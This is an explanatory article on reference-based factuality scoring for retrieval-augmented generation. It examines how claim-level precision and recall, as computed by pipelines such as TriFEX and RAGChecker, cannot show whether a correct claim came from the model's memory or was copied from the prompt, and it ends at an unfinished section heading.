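# Reference-based factuality scores when the prompt already contains the facts

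## What reference-based precision and recall count

A reference-based factuality score measures how far a language model's answer agrees with a reference text that the evaluator treats as correct. The evaluator breaks the answer into short statements, checks each one against the reference, and reports the share that the reference supports. Researchers use such scores mostly for long answers (biographies, reports, technical descriptions), where marking the whole answer right or wrong would hide most of the detail. The score measures only agreement, so a matching statement counts the same whether the model learned the fact in training or copied it from the prompt.

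Prompts often contain such facts because of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a RAG system, a search component finds passages relevant to the user's message and adds them to the prompt, the text the model reads before answering. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system that joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia. The paper calls the index non-parametric memory and the generator's trained weights parametric memory. Parametric knowledge is therefore what a model can produce from its weights without being given it in the prompt. When no retrieved document contained the right answer to a test question, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, although some of those documents may have held useful clues.

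### Four texts and one spectrum analyzer

Oestreich, Bley and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge and Retrieval Behavior in RAG Fine-Tuning for Electronic Design Automation*, studied a RAG task from electronics. A user sends a short project brief, and the model expands it into a full project description with the help of retrieved documents. Their evaluation pipeline, TriFEX, compares four texts:

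- the answer, which the model writes;
- the reference (R), the description that counts as correct, which the model does not see when it answers;
- the context (C), meaning the retrieved documents in the prompt;
- the user input (U), meaning the user's own message, including any facts it states.

Context and user input together make up the prompt.

One item in the paper's appendix asks for the design of a spectrum analyzer, an instrument that shows how a signal's strength spreads across frequencies. The request specifies a quad-channel, 12-bit analog-to-digital converter (a chip that turns a voltage into numbers) running at 1.6 GSPS, or 1.6 billion samples per second. The retrieved document is a manufacturer's text about a test board for a converter with the same specifications, and the reference repeats them. A model that writes "12-bit, quad-channel, 1.6 GSPS" therefore agrees with the reference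 on three points, all of which it could have copied from either the request or the retrieved document.

Other facts in the same item fall differently.

| Fact | User input | Context | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-bit, quad-channel converter at 1.6 GSPS | yes | yes | yes |
| Power from the mains or from a battery | yes | no | yes |
| Digital down converter | no | yes | yes |
| Uses in telecommunications and medical imaging | no | no | yes |
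| Part number ADC12QJ1600-Q1 | no | yes | no |

This much overlap arises because Oestreich and colleagues derived the reference, the user message and the context from the same source text. They collected about 14,000 descriptions of publicly available reference designs, each of which served as the relevant context. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each one as a longer project description without manufacturer names, which became the reference. Each reference was then shortened to a vaguer user message. The average reference is 848 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, compared with 170 for the user message and 228 for the context, so it has room for material that the prompt lacks. GPT-4o probably added some of that material. The telecommunications and medical uses, for instance, do not appear in the manufacturer's text.

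### Claims, precision and F1

Reference-based precision and recall count claims, each of which is one checkable statement taken from a text. Evaluators often store a claim as a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (converter, has sampling rate, 1.6 GSPS). Language models usually extract and match the claims, and they make mistakes at both steps.

With the claims in hand, precision is a simple fraction:

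precision = generated claims that the reference supports / all generated claims

A hypothetical answer makes 100 claims, and the reference supports 60 of them. The prompt also states 40 of those 60, but not the other 20. Of the 40 claims that the reference does not support, 12 appear in the prompt and 28 appear in neither text. Precision is 60/100, or 60%, and it would be the same whether the prompt stated all of the supported claims or none.

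Some of the 40 unsupported claims may be true, because a reference can omit facts. The choice of reference can also change the score considerably. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retested five training methods meant to make models more factual. When they checked the models' biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for every method that produced long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

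Precision alone also favours caution, since a model that writes one safe sentence can score 100%. Recall is the counterweight. It is the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers. The usual summary of the two is F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays low when either component is low.

### Two ways of counting recall

There is less agreement about what to count in recall. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, go through the reference. They extract its claims and ask of each one whether the answer entails it, that is, whether the claim follows from what the answer says:

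recall (RAGChecker) = reference claims that the answer entails / all reference claims

Oestreich and colleagues reuse the numerator of precision and change only what stands below the line:

recall (TriFEX) = generated triples that the reference supports / all reference triples

RAGChecker's and TriFEX's formulas agree if each supported generated claim matches exactly one reference claim and no two match the same one. Long answers rarely meet this condition. A model may state the sampling rate in the overview, the section on modules and the summary, perhaps in wording different enough that the statements remain three separate triples. All three then match the same reference triple, which RAGChecker's formula counts as one covered fact and TriFEX's counts as three.

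Suppose the reference for the invented answer contains 80 claims, and the answer's 60 supported claims cover only 45 of them because some repeat each other. Recall is then 45/80, or 56%, by the first formula and 60/80, or 75%, by the second. F1 is 58% or 67%, respectively. The second formula, as printed, also allows recall above 100%. Against a reference of 50 claims, the same answer would have a recall of 60/50, or 120%.

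The published results show how much answer length can matter. TriFEX's precision and recall share a numerator, so recall divided by precision is the number of generated triples per reference triple. The table lists this ratio for three of the models that Oestreich and colleagues tested with relevant documents in the prompt. All three belong to the open-weight Qwen2.5 family and have 7 or 72 billion parameters. PA-RAG, one of the study's five recipes for fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), mixes relevant with irrelevant documents.

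| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Generated triples per reference triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72B, not fine-tuned | 53.61 | 91.42 | 67.59 | about 1.7 |
| 7B, not fine-tuned | 54.09 | 74.25 | 62.59 | about 1.4 |
| 7B, fine-tuned with PA-RAG | 68.48 | 69.11 | 68.79 | about 1.0 |

The two models without fine-tuning have almost the same precision, so the larger model's 17-point lead in recall comes from writing more triples. Those extra triples may have covered parts of the reference that the smaller model missed, or they may have repeated points already made. The published figures are compatible with both, and only a count over the reference's own triples would show which happened. The apparent loss of recall from fine-tuning calls for the same caution. Oestreich and colleagues attribute it to shorter answers, which contained roughly 30 to 40% fewer triples than the base model's.

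Like TriFEX, *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) calculates recall by counting claims in the answer. It adopts a measure called F1@K, in which recall is the number of supported generated claims divided by a target number K, capped at 1. K is the median number of claims that the tested models produce for a type of task, so the measure uses no list of required facts. The cap keeps recall from exceeding 100%, but repetition still helps an answer reach the target. Amatya and colleagues confirmed that VeriScore gives credit for repeated claims and for true claims unrelated to the question. They also found that changing the set of models used to calculate K moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

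Padding an answer does lower its precision. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that longer answers contain a smaller share of correct claims, mainly because the model uses up its more reliable knowledge first. This discourages padding when a model writes from memory, but it should do so much less when the prompt supplies correct facts to restate.

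### How claim-level scoring arose

The present form of these scores comes from *FActScore*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked models for short biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported with unsupported information. They therefore split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and reported the percentage that Wikipedia supported. They deliberately tied the score to a chosen source of knowledge and made no claim about truth in general. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

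The second figure surprised Min and colleagues, who remarked that a system with search ought to get a perfect score if it copies from the right Wikipedia page. Perfect copying and perfect memory would therefore have earned the same score even in this first version. That is acceptable for a user who only wants a correct biography. Min and colleagues left recall, in the sense of coverage, to future work. They illustrated the gap with a biography of Mary I of England that was accurate but did not explain how she returned to the line of succession.

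Two frameworks followed in 2024, from overlapping teams at Amazon and several universities. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *REFCHECKER*, replaced short sentences with triples, partly because short sentences cut from the same passage tend to overlap. In an example from Song and colleagues, an earlier extraction method split one remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. In Hu and colleagues' tests, checking triples gave results 4 to 9 points better than checking larger or looser units. They also separated claims that the reference contradicts from claims that it neither supports nor contradicts.

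The benchmark had three settings. The model answered from memory in the first, received retrieved documents of mixed quality in the second, and received a clean source text in the third. The share of contradicted claims fell from 25% to 13% to 6%. In the second and third settings, however, the text in the prompt was also the reference. A high score there shows that the model stayed close to that text, which is the right thing to measure in a summary, but it does not measure parametric knowledge.

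RAGChecker, the second of the Amazon frameworks, kept the reference answer separate from the retrieved passages and added recall and F1. With the two separated, it could check whether the passages also contained each correct claim. The reference answers and passages were still closely related, because for six of the ten subject areas in the benchmark, Ru and colleagues had GPT-4 expand short answers into long reference answers using passages from the collections that the RAG systems then searched.

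More recent work has concentrated on omissions. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build a list of reference facts from retrieved evidence, merge near-duplicates, and check whether the answer covers each fact. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for its centrality to the topic, and weighted recall is the covered facts' share of the total weight. Because recall is counted over reference facts, repeating a claim does not raise it. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims per reference fact and reached a recall of 44.4%, while GPT-4o mini wrote 5.2 and reached 42.6%, with precision ten points higher. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, doubt that any flat list of facts can capture completeness, because some answers need their steps in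 the right order and others need only a few examples out of many acceptable ones.

### Who needs to separate knowledge from copying

The distinction matters most to someone who has fine-tuned a model on a specialist field. In the electronics study, when the prompt included relevant documents, the five fine-tuned versions of the 7B model scored 10 to 14 points higher in precision than the original. The models may have learned some electronics, but they may also have learned to copy specifications from the prompt more accurately, or to end their answers before running out of facts to include. Oestreich and colleagues wanted to credit training only for the electronics knowledge, so they devised a further measure that excludes every claim already stated in the prompt.

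Other papers test models without the documents. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) needed models that had learned their training material, so it tested them on multiple-choice questions with no context before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for one model and from 53.8% to 96.8% for another. In *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), a generator network turns a document into a small set of additional weights. The model then answers questions without the document, because a correct answer with the document available would prove little about the weights.

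*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores recall of facts from memory and fidelity to a supplied document on separate tests. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on the document test and 30.6% on the memory test, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. The tests use different questions, so scores on one are not directly comparable with scores on the other, but each model beat the other on one test, and a single blended score would have hidden that.

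People who build RAG systems often want the opposite of what a fine-tuner wants. Ru and colleagues argue that if the system is supposed to rely on its documents alone, a lower share of correct claims from the model's own knowledge is better. For example, if the manufacturer revises the specification of the converter in the spectrum analyzer, the description should follow the new document, and a model that writes 1.6 GSPS from memory will then be wrong.

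## Why a correct claim does not reveal its source

An out-of-date figure in an answer probably came from the model's memory. But the document and the model's memory usually agree, and then a copied figure looks exactly like a remembered one. Better text matching does not help tell them apart.

### Two models, one answer

The hypothetical answer from the previous section makes 100 claims. The reference supports 60 of them, and the prompt also states 40 of those 60. Two quite different models could have written the answer.

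Model A learned all 60 facts in training and takes only the task from the prompt. Model B learned only the 20 facts that the prompt lacks and copies the other 40 from the prompt. Suppose the 40 claims without support in the reference are also the same in both answers, so that the two texts match word for word.

A reference-based score depends on the texts and on nothing else:

score = f(answer, reference, context, user input)

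Models A and B received the same prompt and wrote the same answer, so all four inputs to the score are identical and both models must get the same precision, 60%. An evaluator who also counts overlap will find 40 of the 60 correct claims in the prompt for each model. A stricter judge or a longer reference might change these numbers, but by the same amount for both.

Real models would rarely produce identical text, so wording can give some evidence of copying, such as a long passage that matches the retrieved document word for word. But product descriptions are public, so a model may have memorised the same passage in training, and a model that paraphrases what it copies leaves no such match. Claim-level scoring also discards most of this evidence, because it reduces sentences to short statements. TriFEX further standardises the subjects and predicates of its triples so that differences in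 wording matter less.

The evaluator therefore needs evidence beyond these four texts to tell A from B. For example, if the evaluator deletes the 40 facts from the prompt and asks again, only A can still supply them.

### What the counts can still establish

The counts do set limits. Let m be the number of correct claims that came from memory, and assume for now that every correct claim came either from memory or from the prompt. The 20 claims that the prompt lacks must then have come from memory, so m is at least 20. The other 40 could have come from either source, so m is at most 60:

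20 ≤ m ≤ 60

Model A sits at the upper limit and model B at the lower. The general form is:

correct claims absent from the prompt ≤ m ≤ all correct claims

The gap between the upper and lower limits on m is the number of correct claims that the prompt also states. With 5 such claims, m would lie between 55 and 60, a difference that would rarely matter. With 60, m could be anything from 0 to 60. The counts give no reason to prefer the middle of the range, so reporting "about 40" would be a guess.

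The range is wide in practice too. When Oestreich and colleagues gave relevant documents to the model they had fine-tuned with PA-RAG, the reference supported 68% of its triples, but only 24% were both supported and absent from the prompt. On the same assumptions, memory supplied between 24% and 68% of all the model's triples.

Those assumptions are generous. If the matching step overlooks a paraphrase in the prompt for 5 of the 20 claims, the lower limit should be 15. A model can also guess that an unfamiliar instrument has a USB port, and it will often be right because many instruments do. It can also infer a claim from the prompt. If the prompt gives four channels at 1.6 billion samples per second each, and the reference gives the total of 6.4 billion, the total counts as absent from the prompt even though the model needed only arithmetic to get it. Overlooked matches, guesses and inferences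 all reduce the lower limit, in the worst case to zero. The upper limit is more reliable because only mistakes in matching claims to the reference can change it.

### Knowing, using and stating

Even an exact value of m would not show how many of the facts a model has learned, which is what most evaluators want to know. Suppose a third model learned all 60 facts, as A did, but copies 40 of them from the prompt. It writes the same answer as A and B, and its m is 20, like B's, although it knows three times as many of the facts as B.

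It helps to ask three things separately. A model knows a fact if it can produce it when nothing in the prompt states it. It uses that knowledge if the stored fact, rather than the prompt, brings about the claim in this particular answer. And it states the fact if the claim appears in the answer. For a single fact that is also in the prompt, the combinations look like this:

| What happens | Knows it | Uses that knowledge | States it |
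|---|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the fact (A) | yes | yes | yes |
| The model copies a fact it never learned (B) | no | no | yes |
| The model copies a fact it also knows | yes | no | yes |
| The model knows the fact and leaves it out | yes | no | no |

Precision and recall register only the last column. A fine-tuner needs the first, and the builder of a RAG system often needs the second.

Models often already know the facts in the documents they are given. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 questions from popular RAG benchmarks without any documents. It answered 50% correctly on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 75% on QASC, a set of science questions. With the right documents in the prompt, it answered about 84% and 93% correctly. If the documents seldom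 turned a right answer into a wrong one, GPT-5 could have given roughly four-fifths of its correct QASC answers without them. The accuracy figures do not show whether it recalled those answers or took them from the documents.

The last row of the table is harder to observe. The fine-tuned electronics models wrote shorter answers than the original, and they may well have retained some of the facts they left out. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen material from a trained model, gives more direct evidence. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) examines models whose outputs suggested that the material had been removed. Simple classifiers could still identify the texts targeted for removal from the models' internal activations. This doesn't show that the facts in those texts could be recovered. But a model can evidently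 contain information that its answers don't reveal, so low recall is only weak evidence that the information is missing.

### Support and cause

Researchers use "attribution" to mean both finding a text that supports a claim and finding what made the model write the claim. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution, and define each in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*.

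Corroborative attribution compares the content of an output span z with that of a source s. The evaluator returns 1 if s corroborates z and 0 otherwise. Corroboration may mean that the source contains the same words, that the span paraphrases the source fairly, or that the span follows logically from it.

Contributive attribution scores, from 0 to 1, how much source s caused model M to produce output z, compared with the same model trained without s. Worledge and colleagues illustrate one version with a model that gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model is retrained without a particular document and now answers "at least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed, because the new answer no longer supports the exact figure. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the document does not count as a contributor, because the diameter is the same.

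The model M appears only in the second definition. Worledge and colleagues point out that a set of corroborating sources remains valid if a different model produces the same output. In the earlier example of models A and B, the prompt corroborates 40 correct claims in both answers but contributed them to only one answer.

Their formal definition covers training documents, and they also discuss text in the prompt in an appendix. A causal test takes much less compute for prompt text, since the evaluator can delete a passage and rerun the model without retraining it.

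A source can support a claim it did not help produce, as when a system writes an answer and then adds a citation that fully supports it. A document can also influence an answer without supporting it, since methods that trace the influence of training data sometimes flag documents whose content is unrelated to the answer.

RAGChecker and TriFEX both test whether a text supports a claim. Oestreich and colleagues describe TriFEX as attributing claims "to their origin", but its judge model only searches each text for triples that support the claim. In their appendix, they acknowledge that many claims counted as supported by the reference could also have come from the prompt, and conclude that precision and recall cannot always isolate parametric knowledge.

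Causal tests can also be misleading when the model's memory and the prompt contain the same fact. If the evaluator deletes the fact from the prompt, the model may still recall it, and if the evaluator could erase it from memory instead, the model might copy it from the prompt. The answer stays the same in both cases, so a simple before-and-after comparison makes it look as if neither source mattered. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* reports a version of this problem, in which a passage that supports the answer gets a score near zero because the model already has the information.

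### Information that two sources share

Information theory can describe facts that two sources share. Its basic measure, mutual information, is how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, usually counted in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed splitting the information that several sources carry about an outcome, a method now called partial information decomposition. With two sources there are four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide (redundant information), and what only their combination provides (synergistic information).

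Let F be a fact, M the model's memory and P the prompt. Then:

I(F; M and P together) = unique to M + unique to P + redundant + synergistic

I(F; M) = unique to M + redundant

I(F; P) = unique to P + redundant

Suppose converters come in two equally common versions, 12-bit and 14-bit, and the model's memory and the prompt both contain the right one in every one of many projects. Each source alone provides one bit of information about the version, and the two together still provide only one. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves "unique to P + synergistic = 0". Neither part can be negative, so both are zero. Subtracting the third equation from the first likewise shows that nothing is unique to M. The whole bit is redundant, so there is no basis for crediting it to the memory alone or the prompt alone.

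That is the case for model A on the 40 shared facts. Model B's memory contains none of them, so for B the information is unique to the prompt. The decomposition can distinguish the two models only because it takes the contents of memory as an input, and those have to be measured first. It also doesn't show which source a model used, since the third model, which knows the shared facts but copies them from the prompt, has the same decomposition as A.

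Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, give a small example that contains unique, redundant and synergistic information. The outcome consists of three random bits. One source holds the first bit, the second bit and a scrambled copy of the third. The other holds the second bit and the key that unscrambles the third. The first bit is unique to the first source, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic, since recovering it takes both the scrambled copy and the key. Measured separately, the first source provides two bits about the outcome and the second provides one. These add up to the correct total of three only because the sum counts the shared bit twice and misses the scrambled one. Something similar to synergy occurs in RAG when the prompt gives only a part number and the model has memorized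 the datasheet, since neither is enough by itself to specify the converter.

All of these quantities describe distributions. Williams and Beer stress that mutual information is an average over possible outcomes, and estimating it takes many cases. Goel and colleagues applied the method to unlearning by training classifiers on a model's internal representations of many texts before and after unlearning, which gave figures for the whole dataset. An evaluator could in principle estimate how much information a model's memory and its prompts share across a thousand converters, but that estimate would not show where "1.6 GSPS" in one particular answer came from.

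Researchers also disagree about how to measure redundancy, because three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Williams and Beer define it by taking, for each outcome, the smallest amount of information that any source provides, then averaging over outcomes. If the outcome is a pair of independent coin flips and each source reports one flip, both sources provide one bit about every outcome, so the formula gives one bit of redundancy even though the sources have nothing in common. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) found this definition not fully satisfactory and proposed another. One proposed requirement, the identity axiom, rules out the coin-flip result, but *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that once there are three sources, no decomposition can satisfy it along with Williams and Beer's axioms and keep every part non-negative. Memory, context and user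 input are three sources, which is a practical reason to merge context and user input into a single prompt.

### Overlap built into the test data

How much a score leaves uncertain about a claim's source depends largely on how the test's designers built the dataset. They need questions that their documents can answer and a reliable reference for each question. The easiest way to get the documents, questions and references is to start from one text and derive the rest.

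In the electronics dataset, the references, contexts and user messages all derive from the same texts, so removing the documents removes only part of the overlap. When Oestreich and colleagues removed them, the user's message alone still supported 39% of the claims the 7B model wrote before fine-tuning.

This way of building the data also affects the claims that should be most informative, those that only the reference supports. A model may list telecommunications and medical imaging among the spectrum analyzer's uses because its training covered the field, or because it produces the same stock examples as GPT-4o.

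Question-answering benchmarks often start from documents too. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) describes three, RGB, Ragas and ARES, in which a language model writes both the questions and the reference answers from chunks of the collection that the RAG system will search. ARES then keeps only the questions for which a search finds the original chunk. This filter makes the retrieval test cleaner, but it also makes the prompt more likely to contain the reference answer. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) likewise generates new questions from the documents behind HotpotQA and a similar benchmark, MuSiQue.

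van Elburg and colleagues compared generated questions of this sort with human ones. The two sets ranked RAG systems similarly when the systems differed in how they retrieved documents, but often disagreed when the systems used different language models. The researchers suggest differences in the type of question and a bias towards certain writing styles as possible causes. Answers that any competent model can copy might also hide differences in what the models know, although the experiment did not test this. Human authorship does not remove the overlap in any case. In SQuAD, one of the human-written sets they used, people wrote the questions, but the answers are phrases taken directly from Wikipedia.

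In writing benchmarks, the reference tends to overlap with the user's message. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects Chinese texts by human writers and has a language model write an instruction from each one. The instruction includes a summary of the text and, for some tasks, an outline. *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) asks a model to write a scientific abstract from its title and keywords taken from the abstract, or a Reddit post from its summary. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) still uses prompts of this kind. This overlap isn't a flaw in a test of style or structure, but LongLaMP scores answers partly by the words they share with the original, so a model earns some credit for repeating keywords from the prompt.

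Training data can also be built by writing the answer before the request, as in the electronics dataset. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026), a language model writes an answer from a source passage and then writes a user request to fit it. *HSS-Synth* (2026) goes further and tells the model to list in the instruction the key data and main examples that the finished text must include. Fine-tuning on such pairs gives a model practice in copying facts from the request into the answer. If the test set was built the same way, that skill alone could raise the model's precision.

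## Extracting claims and matching them to sources

If language models extract or match claims wrongly, those mistakes affect every count of how many claims the prompt also states. Oestreich and colleagues published the full instructions that TriFEX gives its models, so readers can see where the models might miss a match.

### From text to triples

TriFEX first extracts triples from all four texts using Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model. Oestreich and colleagues adapted the extraction instructions from RAGChecker's. Each triple must contain exactly one requirement or measurement, include only what the text states explicitly, and keep numbers and units as written.

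The extractor also rewrites each triple's subject and predicate in a standard form. Subjects become lowercase and singular, and where possible they come from a short list of categories such as "power management module". Comparison signs go into the predicate, so a minimum of 85% becomes (System, shall maintain ≥, 85%).

These rules remove some differences in wording but can create others. In the spectrum analyzer example, the AC and battery options belong to a power supply in the user message and to "the design" in the reference. The rules change "the design" to "System" but treat a power supply as a separately named module, so the same fact can have two different subjects when the comparison begins.

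Normalising can also lose information. In one worked example in the instructions, the original sentence requires a peak power conversion efficiency above 85% over a range of input voltages. The resulting triple, (System, shall maintain ≥, 85% across 100 to 425 VDC), omits the word "efficiency", so the judge could easily match it to a claim about some other quantity.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes three tests of extraction. The claims must follow from the source text, they must cover all of its verifiable content, and each must keep enough context for a fact-checker to reach the right verdict. Gaps in coverage are the hardest failures to notice because the omitted claims don't appear in the extractor's output. They are also the most harmful when extracting from the prompt. If the extractor misses a fact there, no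 candidate triple will state it, and a claim that the model copied from the prompt may count as absent from it.

An extractor designed to be cautious can cause this problem. Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify method discards any sentence whose ambiguity it cannot resolve, even if part of the sentence is clear. That makes sense for fact-checking an answer, but applied to a prompt, it would leave out facts that the model was free to copy.

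### Seven candidates and one judge

If an answer yields 60 triples and the other three texts yield 100 in total, there are 6,000 possible pairs. TriFEX reduces these to 420 by shortlisting seven candidates for each generated triple: two from the user input, two from the context and three from the reference. To choose them, it uses a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to convert every triple into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then selects the triples from each text whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the generated triple's vector, a measure based on the angle between the two.

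Another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, judges each generated triple against a numbered list of candidates labelled with their sources. It returns the numbers of the candidates that support the triple, and TriFEX records all of their sources. TriFEX could label a triple about the 1.6 GSPS sampling rate with all three sources, and one about medical imaging with only the reference. If the judge returns an empty list, the triple has no recorded support.

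Even with the shortlist, the method takes a lot of compute. Oestreich and colleagues ran it on 512 of their 4,000 test items, and the evaluation took about 100 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, compared with about 46 hours for training.

### Checking claims against whole texts

RAGChecker checks each claim from the answer once against the full reference answer and once against the retrieved passages, without making a shortlist first. Its tools come from RefChecker, in which Hu and colleagues give the checker a question, a list of passages and one triple, and ask for a one-word verdict of entailment, contradiction or neutral. A single supporting passage is enough for entailment.

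This arrangement avoids two of TriFEX's risks. The passages remain as running text, so the extractor cannot drop a fact from them, and a verdict on the reference cannot displace a verdict on the context. However, the original RAGChecker does not check claims against the user's message, and its checker must process much more text. In Ru and colleagues' experiments, the context was 20 passages of 300 tokens each, or about 6,000 tokens, compared with seven short triples for TriFEX's judge.

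Long and messy sources also seem harder to check. Ru and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B as both extractor and checker on RefChecker's human-labelled responses. Its verdicts on whole responses matched the human labels 78% of the time when the source was a clean text and 72% when it was a set of retrieved passages.

A checker can also mark a claim as supported when the source doesn't support it. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo blank out the subject or object of a claim wherever the source text mentioned it, so the correct verdict should have been neutral. With clean source texts, GPT-4 still marked 36 to 37% of the claims as supported, and Claude 2 marked about 62%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the checkers' own knowledge, although the blanked texts may still have contained clues. Newer models may do better. In a count of overlap, this error would count facts as being in the prompt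 when they aren't.

### The human validation

Oestreich and colleagues checked both of TriFEX's steps by hand. For extraction, they took eight triples from each of 128 examples and compared them with their source texts. Of these 1,024 triples, 97.19% were faithful.

That figure is a precision, so it doesn't show how many facts the extractor missed. Recall, which measures this, can be much lower. When Hu and colleagues measured both for several extractors, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral had a precision of 82% and a recall of 68%, while GPT-4 had 92% and 89%.

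For attribution, the annotators looked at 256 generated triples, each with its seven candidates, and decided which candidates were sources. The judge's labels agreed with theirs 80.13% of the time. The annotators saw only the shortlisted candidates, so this figure excludes errors where a supporting triple was left off the shortlist or the extractor missed a prompt fact. The accuracy of the whole pipeline is therefore probably lower.

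Four members of the team divided the examples among themselves, and the paper reports no agreement rate between annotators. Hu and colleagues had 23% of their roughly 11,000 triples labelled twice, with 95% agreement.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. In the invented tally of 100 claims, the prompt states 52 and lacks 48. Suppose the judge gets the prompt label wrong for 20 claims, so its accuracy is 80%. If all 20 are claims it missed in the prompt, it will count only 32 claims as stated there. If all 20 are claims it wrongly marked as stated in the prompt, it will count 72. With ten errors of each kind, it will reach the correct total of 52 despite the 20 wrong labels.

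Repeating the evaluation doesn't show that the scores are correct either. Over five runs of the 7B model before fine-tuning, TriFEX's measures had standard deviations of roughly 0.4 to 1.5 points, so the results are repeatable. But if the judge drops the same labels each time, the scores will be consistent and still wrong.

### How a prompt-supported claim loses its label

The shortlist has room for only two triples from each part of the prompt. The spectrum analyzer's user message gives the converter's channels, resolution and sampling rate in one sentence, which the extractor should split into separate triples. Because embeddings measure similarity rather than support, a generated triple about the sampling rate might be closest to the triples about channels and resolution, and the source triple about the sampling rate would then be left out. Oestreich and colleagues acknowledge that the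 shortlist may omit valid evidence.

The limit may affect the reference even more, because the average reference is five times as long as the average user message but has only three places on the shortlist, compared with two for the message. A claim that loses its reference label no longer counts as correct, so the shortlist can lower precision as well as hide overlap.

The judge is told to list "the minimal set of evidence candidates needed to support the claim". If the user message, the document and the reference all give the sampling rate as 1.6 GSPS, any one of them is sufficient, so a judge that follows the instruction literally will list just one. If it picks the reference, TriFEX records the claim as correct but absent from the prompt, even though the prompt states it twice. If it picks the user message, the claim counts as unsupported by the reference.

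The judge sometimes listed more than one source for a triple. For the PA-RAG model with relevant documents, it found support in both the reference and the prompt for 44% of the triples. But it found support in both the context and the user input for only about 12%, which seems low for two texts with a common origin. The instruction may have led the judge to list fewer sources. The two texts may also share fewer facts than expected, since the user messages are deliberately vague. A stronger judge might not help, because it could follow the instruction more closely.

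The judge may not infer anything beyond what the candidates explicitly state. It therefore cannot match a claim that requires simple arithmetic, such as the converter's total sampling rate in the previous section, or one that combines a fact from the user input with one from the context. Suppose a user wants an instrument to run for eight hours on a battery, and the retrieved document gives the board's power draw as 5 watts. If the model writes that the battery must store 40 watt-hours, the claim counts as absent from both texts because neither contains that figure.

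The ban makes sense because a judge that is free to infer might start from a part number and supply the whole datasheet from memory. The results with blanked-out texts suggest that this is a real danger. RefChecker is somewhat more permissive and accepts a claim that can be directly inferred from the source. But its checker looks for a passage that supports the claim, and RAGChecker leaves the user's message out of the check, so it would probably miss the battery example too.

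An evaluator can avoid choosing between a strict and a loose rule by recording stated and derivable claims separately. The judge would have to list the facts it combined, and a claim would count as derivable only if the prompt stated all of them. Claimify does something similar during extraction by putting brackets around content that the question or context implies but the sentence does not state, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

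### Losing a quarter of the labels

If 25% of the 52 prompt-supported claims in the tally lose their prompt label for any of these reasons, 13 claims are affected. If correct and unsupported claims lose the label at the same rate, 10 of the 13 are correct and 3 are not supported by the reference.

| Claims | True count | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|
| In the reference and the prompt | 40 | 30 |
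| In the reference only | 20 | 30 |
| In the prompt only | 12 | 9 |
| In neither | 28 | 31 |

Precision is still 60%, so the main score does not reveal the error. But the number of correct claims that seem absent from the prompt has risen from 20 to 30, and a third of these are leaks, meaning the prompt does state them. The apparent lower limit on what the model remembered rises by the same amount. The error also inflates parametric knowledge precision (PKP), the share of correct claims among those absent from the prompt, from 42% to 49%.

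The losses may not be spread evenly between correct and incorrect claims. The minimal-set instruction can remove a claim's prompt label only when the reference also supports the claim, because otherwise the judge has no other source to list. If all 13 losses were correct claims, the recorded count of correct claims absent from the prompt would be 33, and 39% of them would be leaks.

### Preventing and measuring the errors

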